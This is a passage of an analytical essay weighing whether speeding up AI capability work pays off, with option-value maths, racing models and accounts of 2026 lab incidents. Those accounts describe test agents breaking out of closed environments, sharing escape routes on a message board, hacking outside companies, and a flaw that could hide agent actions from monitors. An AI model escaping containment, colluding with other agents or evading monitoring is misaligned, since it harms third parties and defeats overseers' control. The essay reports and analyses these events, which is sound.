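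Conjecture objects that nobody can remove an overhang without discovering new capabilities sooner. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step to get better answers. Conjecture says that a small group of hobbyists knew the trick for a few years before it became widely known, and that this delay slowed progress considerably. Christiano thought the delay had almost no effect, because the trick caught on at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it. But if companies adopt new techniques as soon as they are useful, few go unused for long, so capability researchers have little of this kind of overhang to remove.

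### More realistic systems to study

Safety researchers in 2010 had no powerful AI to examine. Today they can give a language model a chance to cheat on a test and see what it does. OpenAI says that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models, and that safety and capabilities often have to advance together.

Companies sometimes have a commercial reason to fix safety problems too. *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* gives the example of InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions before it released ChatGPT. Several people said that some of its answers read like an exam essay by a student trying to hide that they know nothing about the subject. A company that wants to sell accurate answers has to find and stop this kind of bluffing, even if it doesn't care about safety.

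This works best for faults that customers notice. A model that makes up answers about history loses sales, but one that deceives its users without their finding out may still sell well. Christiano accepts that RLHF has this weakness, since it can produce bad behaviour that looks fine to the people rating it.

More capable models are useful to safety researchers, but researchers will eventually get them even if no one speeds up AI development. Byrnes compares speeding up AI by some number of years to putting every safety researcher into hibernation for that long. They would wake up to the same advanced systems, but without the work they could have done in the meantime. He thinks there is plenty of such work to do, including hundreds of open problems in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

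He adds that some work can't be rushed at the end, however many people join in. New concepts take years to develop, persuading sceptics takes years more, and safety tools need building and testing. If researchers found out at the last moment that the whole approach to AGI was unsafe, they would have no time to start again. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that one extra year contains eight billion person-years, so people need to use only a tiny part of it well. Public opinion and relations between rival countries can also change in a year.

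The hibernation comparison is too strong if safety research stalls without better models. One reader of *"Endgame Safety" for AGI* agreed with Byrnes but thought that if AI had stayed at its 2007 level for fifty years, safety researchers would eventually have run out of useful things to do. The reader thought that point was still very far off. Another commenter knew of nobody who seriously believed the crude version that Byrnes attacks, in which people should reach the dangerous stage quickly just because the work there is important. More careful supporters of speed think the final stage would be longer or calmer if it came sooner, which is again an argument about the overhang.

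Grace describes a version of the argument that leads to the opposite policy. If safety research is most productive when AI is advanced, and people can slow AI down only by a limited amount, they should wait until then to slow it down. But waiting to slow AI down is different from speeding it up now, and waiting helps only if somebody is able to slow AI down at that point.

### Keeping careful people in front

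If the engineer is more careful than the runner-up for her job, her replaceability is a reason to do the work, because her refusal would leave it to someone less careful. Similarly, if a cautious company stops capability work, a reckless one may build superintelligence first.

One commenter on *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* gave a reason for speed. When AI can do most research, it may do much of the safety research too, so it matters who owns the best AI then. The commenter counted three leading developers, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and treated Anthropic as the one mainly focused on safety. About a third of automated research might be safety research if it began at once, but the share might fall to an eighth if it began two years later, with five more competitors who cared less about safety.

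Anthropic has since published a figure that makes the one-third share look far too high. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's statement that, during a week in July 2026, safety received about 12% of the computing power for its AI-driven research and about 6% of the computing power for all its AI research. Even the developer that the commenter treated as mainly focused on safety used most of this computing power for other things. If one company in three used 12% for safety and the others used none, the overall share would be 4%. With one in eight, it would be 1.5%, so the share still falls as competitors arrive, but by fewer percentage points. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure, since safety research can take a lot of time without needing many chips.

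Grace questions whether it matters much who wins. If nobody knows how to give a superintelligence acceptable goals, the good intentions of whoever switches it on will make little difference. She admits the world is messier than this, and says she would "still pay a lot to be in the room".

She also built a simple model of two developers that each divide their effort between capabilities and safety. In one example, a rival puts everything into capabilities. An AGI built without any safety work has a 7% chance of destroying the world and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival would spoil a good outcome 5% of the time, while the careful developer never would. The careful developer has a 50% chance of winning if it races. If it does only safety work, it is certain to lose, but half of that work helps the rival.

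In the model, the careful developer should do only safety work, even though racing looks like the obvious choice. By a rough calculation, bringing the rival halfway to safety halves the combined 14% risk, a gain of about 7 percentage points. Letting the rival win every time instead of half the time loses about 2.5 points, because the rival spoils one good outcome in twenty. Grace warns that her models are probably not very good and that other plausible numbers favour racing. For instance, if only a tenth of the safety work reached the rival, the gain would be about 1.4 points and the careful developer would do better to race.

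A careful developer must also be willing to slow down at the right moment. OpenAI promised in its statement to change its plans significantly if the dangers of releasing new models came to outweigh the benefits. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's “Planning For AGI And Beyond”* compares this to a hypothetical fine statement on climate change in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

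OpenAI has since slowed down at least once. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The pause is better evidence than a promise that OpenAI is willing to slow down, although it came only after the hack.

### AI that speeds up AI research

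AI now does some capability work. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, measures how much of the company's own AI research its model Claude does. The scale runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for no human involvement. At level 3, Claude "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", and can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

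Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did not reach level 5 in any area.

Anthropic reported all these figures itself, and Claude helped produce them. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks, and separate Claude models then gave the ratings. The rise from under 1% to 26% may also make the change look more sudden than it was, because a modest improvement can move many tasks from level 3 to level 4 at once.

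A high score doesn't measure how much faster AI is improving. If the tasks that Claude leads once took 26% of the researchers' time and now take none, while everything else takes as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be lower, since people still have to supervise those tasks, or higher, since Claude also helps with most of the others.

The slow steps that limit other industries also exist inside AI companies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic says that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so reviewing now holds up the work. OpenAI, also drawing on its own records, says that each researcher was running more experiments in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). But it reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took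 its agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once, and that researchers handed over very little of the high-level planning.

Even complete automation might not make progress keep accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration, though people often confuse the two. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's outputs become its later inputs, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. Self-sustaining acceleration is much rarer and requires AI to keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power for training.

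In a hypothetical company that has automated all its research, each doubling of its AI's ability doubles the research it can do in a month. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes three quarters as long, and progress speeds up. If it needs twice as much, every doubling takes the same time. If it needs three times as much, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, and progress slows down even though the research is fully automated. Predicting an acceleration therefore requires knowing how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which the automation index doesn't measure.

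The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures that Anthropic considered in June 2026. Progress could stall, AI could keep making research more efficient while people choose the direction of that research, or AI could take over its own improvement completely. Anthropic places itself in the second of these futures. It thinks a stall is unlikely because it has seen no sign of one, though it also has a commercial interest in progress continuing.

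Automation also changes how people check the work. Raj reports that in August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see about 50 of the most serious. Nobody could read all the flagged transcripts, so the safety of the research depends increasingly on whether the automatic monitors detect the right things. Capability work that makes the agents better at research could also make them better at evading the monitors.

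A stronger feedback loop also makes the "safest quadrant" harder to reach. OpenAI itself expected that even a takeoff that started slowly would probably be fast in its final stages, once AI could speed up its own progress. Short timelines could then lead to a fast takeoff even if no chips were sitting idle.

The loop also makes Christiano's trade of early years for late ones less favorable. He expected half of any speed-up to disappear before superintelligence arrives, because much of what drives AI progress moves at its own pace. As AI does more of the research, the pace depends more on how capable AI already is, so more of the speed-up lasts. If nine tenths of it lasted, a late year would have to be worth ten early ones for going faster now to break even.

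## Whether the option can be left unused

The option version of the freeroll argument works only if people could drop superintelligence as easily as the film company in the earlier example could drop the novelist's book, losing only its $10,000. A defender of the argument can admit that superintelligence might turn out badly and still call the work a cheap option. On this view, researchers build the capability now, and if it later looks too dangerous, people leave it unused and lose only what it cost to build.

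### How often refusal has to work

Suppose using a superintelligence has a 60% chance of a gain of 50 and a 40% chance of a loss of 100. If people could always recognise the bad case and refuse it, they would get either 50 or nothing, and the option would be worth 0.6 × 50 = 30. If they would use the system whatever they found, it would be worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10. The power to refuse is therefore worth 40, and without it the system would not be worth building.

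In practice, refusal would sometimes fail. Call its chance of success *s*, and suppose that building the system and keeping it secure costs 10. The option is then worth

30 − 40 × (1 − *s*) − 10 = 40*s* − 20,

so refusal has to succeed at least half the time for the option to break even. At a success rate of 80% the option is worth 12, and at 30% it loses 8.

People can also refuse good systems by mistake. If they turned down one in five, the option would lose another 6, and they would have to stop 65% of the bad systems to break even.

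People can refuse a dangerous system only if they see the danger in time, they are able to stop, and nobody else can go ahead with the same knowledge. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding, given the others, refusal works 51% of the time, which is barely enough. At 70% each, it works 34% of the time and the option loses about 6. Multiplying the chances may be a little too pessimistic, because strength in one place can make up for weakness in another, as a critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast argued. For example, a company that could shut everything down within a minute would need much less warning.

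### Waiting is an option too

The payoff of zero for not building is also too low, because people who don't build a system today can usually still build it later. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) examined this kind of choice for land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997) later set out the simplest version in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. The owner of a piece of wild land can develop it now, which is permanent, or preserve it and decide again later. The owner doesn't yet know the future benefits of each choice but will learn them before the second decision.

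Suppose developed land will be worth 10 in the second period, and wild land either 0 or 16 with equal probability. The average for wild land is 8, so an owner who looks only at averages develops at once and gets 10. An owner who waits develops if the wild land turns out to be worth 0 and preserves it if it turns out to be worth 16. She gets 13 on average. The difference of 3 is the option value:

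Option value = E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

*D* and *P* are the later benefits of development and preservation, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The option value is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. In this example, she should develop now only if starting early brings in more than 3 extra in the first period.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck studied the same problem for companies in a 1994 book. Say a factory costs $1,000 and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for $100 this year, and from next year they will sell for either $150 or $50 for good, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10%, a company that builds today can expect receipts worth $1,100 and a profit of $100. A company that waits a year builds only if the price has gone up, and then makes $650. Since there is a 50% chance of that, its expected profit is $325,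 or about $295 in today's money. So waiting is worth nearly three times as much as building today, even though building today is profitable on average.

Fisher showed that the two models are mathematically equivalent. The right to postpone has value only because the investor will learn something by waiting, and she can benefit from what she learns only because she hasn't yet committed.

In both models, only someone who has not built anything holds the option, and building uses it up. Capability work may create an option to use superintelligence, but it can also remove the option to wait.

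The worked case shows how much value this might lose. Suppose ten years of other research would reveal whether superintelligence was going to be the good kind. People who waited would build it only in the good case, so waiting would be worth 0.6 × (50 − 10) = 24. Building now is worth 20 with perfect refusal, which is less than 24 because people who wait never spend the 10 on a bad system. With refusal that works 80% of the time, building now is worth only 12. But a ten-year delay also does harm, mainly through the deaths that Bostrom's models count. If that harm takes away more than half of the 24, building now is better than waiting, even with 80% refusal.

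Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had assumed "independent learning", in which the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. A defender of capability work can reasonably reply that this assumption may not hold for AI. If researchers can discover how a superintelligence behaves only by building something close to one, ten years of waiting might teach them very little.

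Even so, people who wait and learn nothing can still build at the end. If there is a 50% chance that the ten years settle the question, waiting is worth 18, the average of 24 and 12. Building now is then better only if the delay destroys more than a third of that value. If people would learn nothing by waiting, there is no reason to wait. I think AI falls somewhere in between, since researchers can learn a lot from the models they already have.

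For waiting to have value, building also has to be hard to undo. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD describes the value of waiting as depending on uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn. An AI company can delete a model in minutes, but that doesn't fully reverse the capability work, because its engineers still know how they trained the model and its rivals still know that somebody has done it.

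### Seeing the danger in time

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed environment, but according to OpenAI's incident report, some found ways to reach the internet and shared these with other agents on an improvised message board. By 4 July their activity had caused an outage in the company's systems, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. Before the tests resumed, its security team blocked one of the routes, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected system, which also happened to wipe the message board.

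In mid-July, the AI company Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its data systems. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

OpenAI's staff acted on the warning within a day, repaired what looked like a security fault, and carried on. An outage alone doesn't show whether the cause was a badly secured server or a group of agents working together to get out.

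The option version also assumes that harm begins when people decide to use a system, but these agents did their damage during a test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several similar cases at other companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse got onto the internet through a misconfigured test and hacked another company. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired.

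None of these intrusions caused a loss anywhere near the 100 in the worked case. But if testing a much more capable system had even a 5% chance of causing such a loss, the expected loss from holding the option would rise from 10 to 15, and refusal would have to work 62.5% of the time.

OpenAI has since looked harder for flaws. Before it restarted training on 1 October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. But three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI says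 it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Outsiders can evidently find problems that a company has missed, but they may find them months after agents had the chance to exploit them.

### Being able to stop

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

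In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares models for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until October.

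OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. This is the closest any company has come to the refusal that the option version needs, because OpenAI left a model unused, at least for now, that customers would have paid for.

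Anthropic went further in November, without an incident to prompt it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for slower progress in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that risk prevention needed time to catch up with what AI could do. Anthropic then moved the pretraining of its next model, the first stage of training, from November to January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it has also paused the general release of new advanced models. It is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to protect its models better against theft.

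All these pauses cost money. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research, and Amodei also describes Anthropic's delays as costly. The companies' willingness to pay is evidence in their favour, but the option's price includes the cost of every later pause as well as the original cost of building.

The pauses with known lengths also lasted only weeks, and the companies planned to resume. In the bad case of the worked example, people have to keep refusing for as long as the system is dangerous, which could be many years. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

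By that standard, a disaster has to be quite likely before stopping makes sense. In the worked case, people who can't tell a good system from a bad one should refuse to use it whenever the chance of the bad outcome is above one in three. A company could think a disaster that likely and still believe that safe AI is possible. Amodei would answer that the chance depends on how carefully companies build and test their models, and that careful work can make it very small. That is reasonable as long as the companies can tell when they have succeeded.

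OpenAI made its own promise on the same day as Amodei's essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

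It would help if everyone agreed on a threshold beforehand, because staff would not have to win the argument for stopping after a valuable model is finished. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and says it would also use other evaluations. I'm not sure perplexity is the right measure. The agents in July were dangerous because of what they could do with tools and with each other, and later training can improve those skills without making a model much better at predicting text.

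### When others have the same knowledge

The film company's option is worth buying because the contract stops the novelist from selling the same rights to a rival studio. AI companies have no such contract, so if one builds a dangerous system and refuses to use it, another can build its own.

Rivals may not take long to catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead. Unless its rivals stop too, a leading company in the bad case can do little more than delay the loss of 100. The delay still has some value if people use it to prepare.

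Models that anyone can download make refusal harder still. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some of their models. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Once a downloadable model becomes dangerously capable, it is too late for anyone to refuse. Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months is for Chinese models in general, so the lag may be somewhat longer for downloadable ones.

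OpenAI describes the same problem, saying it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters in August that there was great urgency to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

A company could reply that its rivals would have built the system anyway, so its own work doesn't take away anyone's chance to wait. That may well be true, although a leading company also shows the others what is possible and saves them some dead ends. But a company that believes this can't call its work an option, because it has said that refusal would make no difference. It has to argue that the world is safer when a careful company builds the system first.

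### A pause at the last moment

Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment is a plan of the same kind. In his example where AGI is ready today, the best pause was 1.3 years.

On Amodei's figures, no company has a lead that long. The pause would have to include the leading company's American rivals, who are a few months behind, and probably the Chinese developers as well. They would all have to agree to it just when the system had become most valuable.

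The plan also needs a clear line between having a system and using it, and AI companies start using their models well before customers do. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. An unreleased model could therefore be helping to build its successor two weeks after its training ends. Amodei calls the wait a small first step towards a speed limit. Bostrom's pause would be more than thirty times as long, but it would do little good if the system spent those 1.3 years designing the next one.

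### Powerful tools without AGI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would rather keep the option to wait. In *Keep the Future Human*, he describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and proposes that governments forbid systems that have all three at or above the level of top human experts. Companies could still build what he calls Tool AI, very capable systems that lack at least one of the three, such as a system that is superhuman at designing proteins but can do nothing else.

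He suggests enforcing this with hard limits on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, partly through security features in the chips themselves. Few companies make such chips, so governments would have few places to inspect. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. More limited systems would be exempt from strict liability.

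Aguirre allows that humanity may one day choose to build something more powerful. He calls that decision irreversible and wants people to make it only when they understand the science and can govern the result. Arrow and Fisher's landowner reasons the same way when she leaves the land wild until she knows what it is worth.

The tools would also bring some benefit in the meantime. Suppose they brought a safe gain of 15, less than a third of the 50 that superintelligence might bring. Building superintelligence as an option would then be the better plan only if refusal worked more than 87.5% of the time. This threshold leaves out the value of being able to build superintelligence later.

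The proposal has two difficulties. The first is that a limit on computing power becomes looser as algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues report that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a company that stayed under a fixed limit for five years could do the equivalent of 243 times as much computing at the end as at the start. The limit would slow these improvements, since researchers need large experiments to find some of them, but governments would probably have to keep tightening the limit.

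The other difficulty is that some tools are only a short step from AGI. If a model is already general and highly intelligent, engineers can make it much more autonomous by letting it act on its own answers, check the results and try again. Turning a protein-design tool into an AGI would take far more work. A government that wanted to preserve the choice would therefore do better to encourage narrow tools than general ones that wait for instructions.

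### Knowledge that nobody can give back

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who worked on AI in the early 2010s and later doubted whether he should have, sees a danger that tools could also pose. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asks whether science will one day discover "recipes for ruin", instructions so simple and cheap that one person or a small group with ordinary education and resources could use them to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of any today. Nielsen thinks people will probably find some eventually if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligence would bring the discovery much closer.

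On this view, whether the AI obeys matters little. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous harm in the hands of a cult such as Aum Shinrikyo, which tried in the 1980s and 1990s to get weapons that would kill nearly everyone. A company might rightly shelve a model because it keeps doing unauthorised things, then release a better-behaved one that helps a dangerous customer.

Knowledge is also harder to shelve than a model. If a system found such a recipe during its first month of testing, its developers could delete the system, but anyone who had read its results would still know the recipe. Developers may also be unable to leave out the dangerous parts of science beforehand. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that "useful and harmful techniques lie everywhere so close together" that nobody can separate them. Aguirre thinks people can govern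 the risks of tools as they govern those of other powerful technologies, but von Neumann's remark is a reason to doubt this for tools that do science.

Nielsen chooses not to argue in detail that people will find recipes for ruin, because he thinks it would require conveying a whole culture of expertise, at far greater length than the rest of his essay. He suspects that people's opinions depend on their training, with physicists and chemists more inclined than economists to believe that the physical world contains such surprises. He adds that a detailed argument is hard to give because any route to disaster that a person can describe today is one that people could find without superintelligence. So the dangers that matter most for the option are the ones nobody can list and test for.

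Nielsen's example of a surprise is the atomic bomb. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, was sure it would never go off. Without a good deal of modern physics, nobody would guess that two lumps of metal, each small enough to carry, could destroy a city when brought together in the right way. But a bomb needs rare material and a large industry to produce it, which has kept small groups from getting one. Other dangerous discoveries might have similar limits. Nielsen expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks and run into new ones.

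The same knowledge can also help defenders. Amodei thinks well-directed AI will be among the best protections against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Nielsen accepts that whether a discovery is ruinous depends partly on what people already have when it arrives. A new virus does little harm to a population that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less frightening if a working shield already exists. This favours developing defences before the capabilities that make them necessary. Doing so doesn't help against a recipe that has no defence, if any such recipe exists. The only safe time to refuse it would be before anyone had looked for it, and people would then be refusing without knowing what they were giving up.

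## Who collects the gains and who bears the losses

Most of the calculations so far have added up everybody's gains and losses. But an engineer, a company or a government deciding whether to build superintelligence receives only some of those gains and bears only some of those losses, so a project that is bad for humanity can be a good bet for all three.

### The researcher

Besides her salary and any shares, the engineer may gain a longer life if superintelligence cures the diseases that would have killed her. She would also die with everyone else in a global catastrophe, so even her private bet is not free. But her work adds only a tiny amount to her own risk of dying.

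*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a value of survival at which an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. In the earlier example, the engineer who took the AI job brought superintelligence forward by an hour and raised the chance that everyone dies by 0.0001 percentage points. At Jones's rate, that extra risk costs her $10. If she is 30, getting the cures an hour sooner is worth about a dollar to her, because few people her age die in any given hour. If she considers only herself, her decision therefore depends on her pay. The same extra risk costs 340 million Americans a total of $3.4 billion.

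### The company

Most companies have limited liability, which means that the owners can lose what they invested but no more. Suppose an AI project has a 90% chance of earning its company 50 and a 10% chance of causing losses of 1,000, of which the company can pay only 100 before it goes bankrupt. These are the expected values for the company and for society as a whole, company included:

- Company: 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = +35
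- Society: 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −55

Other people bear the difference, an expected loss of 90. The company could judge the danger correctly and still go ahead. With these payoffs, the project makes money for its owners whenever the chance of disaster is below 33%, but it benefits society only when that chance is below about 4.8%.

According to *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, Amodei in 2023 put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%. The comparison here shows that an executive could sincerely believe such a figure and still have a profitable project. It proves nothing about Anthropic, because the payoffs are invented.

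Limited liability also weakens a company's incentive to take precautions. If a safety measure costs 10 and halves the risk, it leaves society 42.5 better off. But it lowers the company's expected value from 35 to 32.5, so a company that cares only about profit won't buy it.

The example leaves out the benefit customers get beyond the price they pay, and for a medicine that benefit could be large. Society would break even if other people gained about 61 whenever the project succeeded.

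### The state

A government can gain tax revenue, faster growth and a military advantage. Its fear that a rival will get them first can make a terrible bet look acceptable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, models the United States and China as players in a game. In the simplest version, both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage and grow more slowly. *Against racing to AGI* disputes that racing serves anyone's interest and argues that cooperation, perhaps backed by careful deterrence, offers most of the benefits at much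 lower risk. Both papers could be right about different games, since sabotage stops being the obvious choice if each country can monitor the other and respond.

### Everyone else

People who never invested in AI may still get cheaper software and better medicine, so the public isn't quite in the position of Ben, the poker player who could only tie or lose. But the gains may be uneven. A farmer in Malawi and an engineer at an AI company could both lose their lives, but the farmer owns no shares in the company and may get the new medicines years later.

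Smaller harms also fall on people outside the companies. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* points out that a security flaw costs a software developer nothing until somebody exploits it, and that even then other people often bear the loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of mismatch a market failure. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread across many people, appear late or are hard to trace.

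People who live by their work could lose bargaining power as well as income. If AI makes human labour nearly worthless, the owners of AI might become a permanent upper class. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* argues that this could not last in a democracy, because voters in widespread economic pain would force the government to act. It also says that some democracies may not survive, since AI could help a government watch and punish its opponents.

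### Racing towards an expected loss

Competition can make companies take bets that are bad even for themselves. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety slows the firm down but lowers the risk of "doom", an existential catastrophe. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

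In the model, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that gets there as long as the number of firms is below a critical level. With more firms than that, the expected value is negative, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

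A much simpler example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the winner gains 100 if AGI is safe, and every firm loses 100 if there is doom, including any that dropped out.

| Firms in the race | Risk of doom | Expected value for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | +40 |
| 3 | 45% | +10 |
| 4 | 55% | −10 |

With four firms, even the winner has a negative expected payoff. Each firm has a one-in-four chance of winning, so its expected payoff before the race is 0.45 × 25 − 0.55 × 100, or about −44. If one firm drops out, the other three still carry a 45% risk of doom, so the firm that left expects −45, slightly worse than if it had stayed in. If all four could agree to stop, each would get 0.

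In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. Extra resources reduce the risk of doom if the number of firms is below a critical level, because firms can then do more safety work alongside their capability work, and increase the risk if it is above that level. A limit on computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That would also leave fewer companies in control of the technology, which is a drawback for anyone worried about concentrated power.

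The effect of adding competitors depends on how the race works. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, models players who compete through an unsafe activity that kills them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger rises when a second competitor joins the first, but further competitors make everyone less reckless, presumably because each has a smaller chance of the prize and just as much to lose.

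In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much racing speeds up AI development. His model covers the period from AI that can automate the programming side of AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they instead follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

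In Gan's model, a company keeps racing because a month's delay could lose it the prize. Sharing the danger with the rest of the industry wouldn't be enough to make it hurry. Gan assumes that companies discount the future by 0.25% a month, so a company that counted the industry's whole loss would accept a month's delay if it cut the hazard (roughly the chance of catastrophe, when that chance is small) by at least 0.25 points. Each company counts only its own third of the loss, so it wants a cut of at least 0.75 points. At racing speed, a month's delay would cut the hazard by 8.3 points, which would be reason enough for even a selfish company to slow down if the prize weren't at risk.

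Gan leaves out losses to people outside the companies, and 69 months would be too fast if the rule counted them. He also leaves out what customers would lose by waiting, and counting that would favor moving faster.

### Whether a bigger danger slows the race

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that companies won't slow down, however large the danger is. Suppose the first company to deploy AGI gains 100, the second gains nothing, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that causes each of them a loss of *D*, whichever goes first. Going first is worth 100 − 0.2*D* and going second is worth −0.2*D*. The difference is 100 for any value of *D*, so the disaster doesn't affect the decision.

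*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. When the risk is high enough, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Tan's companies do not have this option, because each assumes that if it waits, the other will deploy and expose it to the same disaster. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether one company's restraint makes its rival slow down too.

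Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can still slow down far too late for the public, because a disaster costs them only their future profits. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and 5% if both keep pace with safety research. The firms do better by both keeping pace only if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 5% a year. At 4% a year, both would still prefer to race, even though a disaster within ten years would be about 33% likely.

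Companies also find it harder to restrain each other if they can hide their progress. A firm that secretly keeps working during a pause can build a lead before its rival notices, and working in secret becomes more tempting the longer the firm can hide its new models.

### A trap, or something people want

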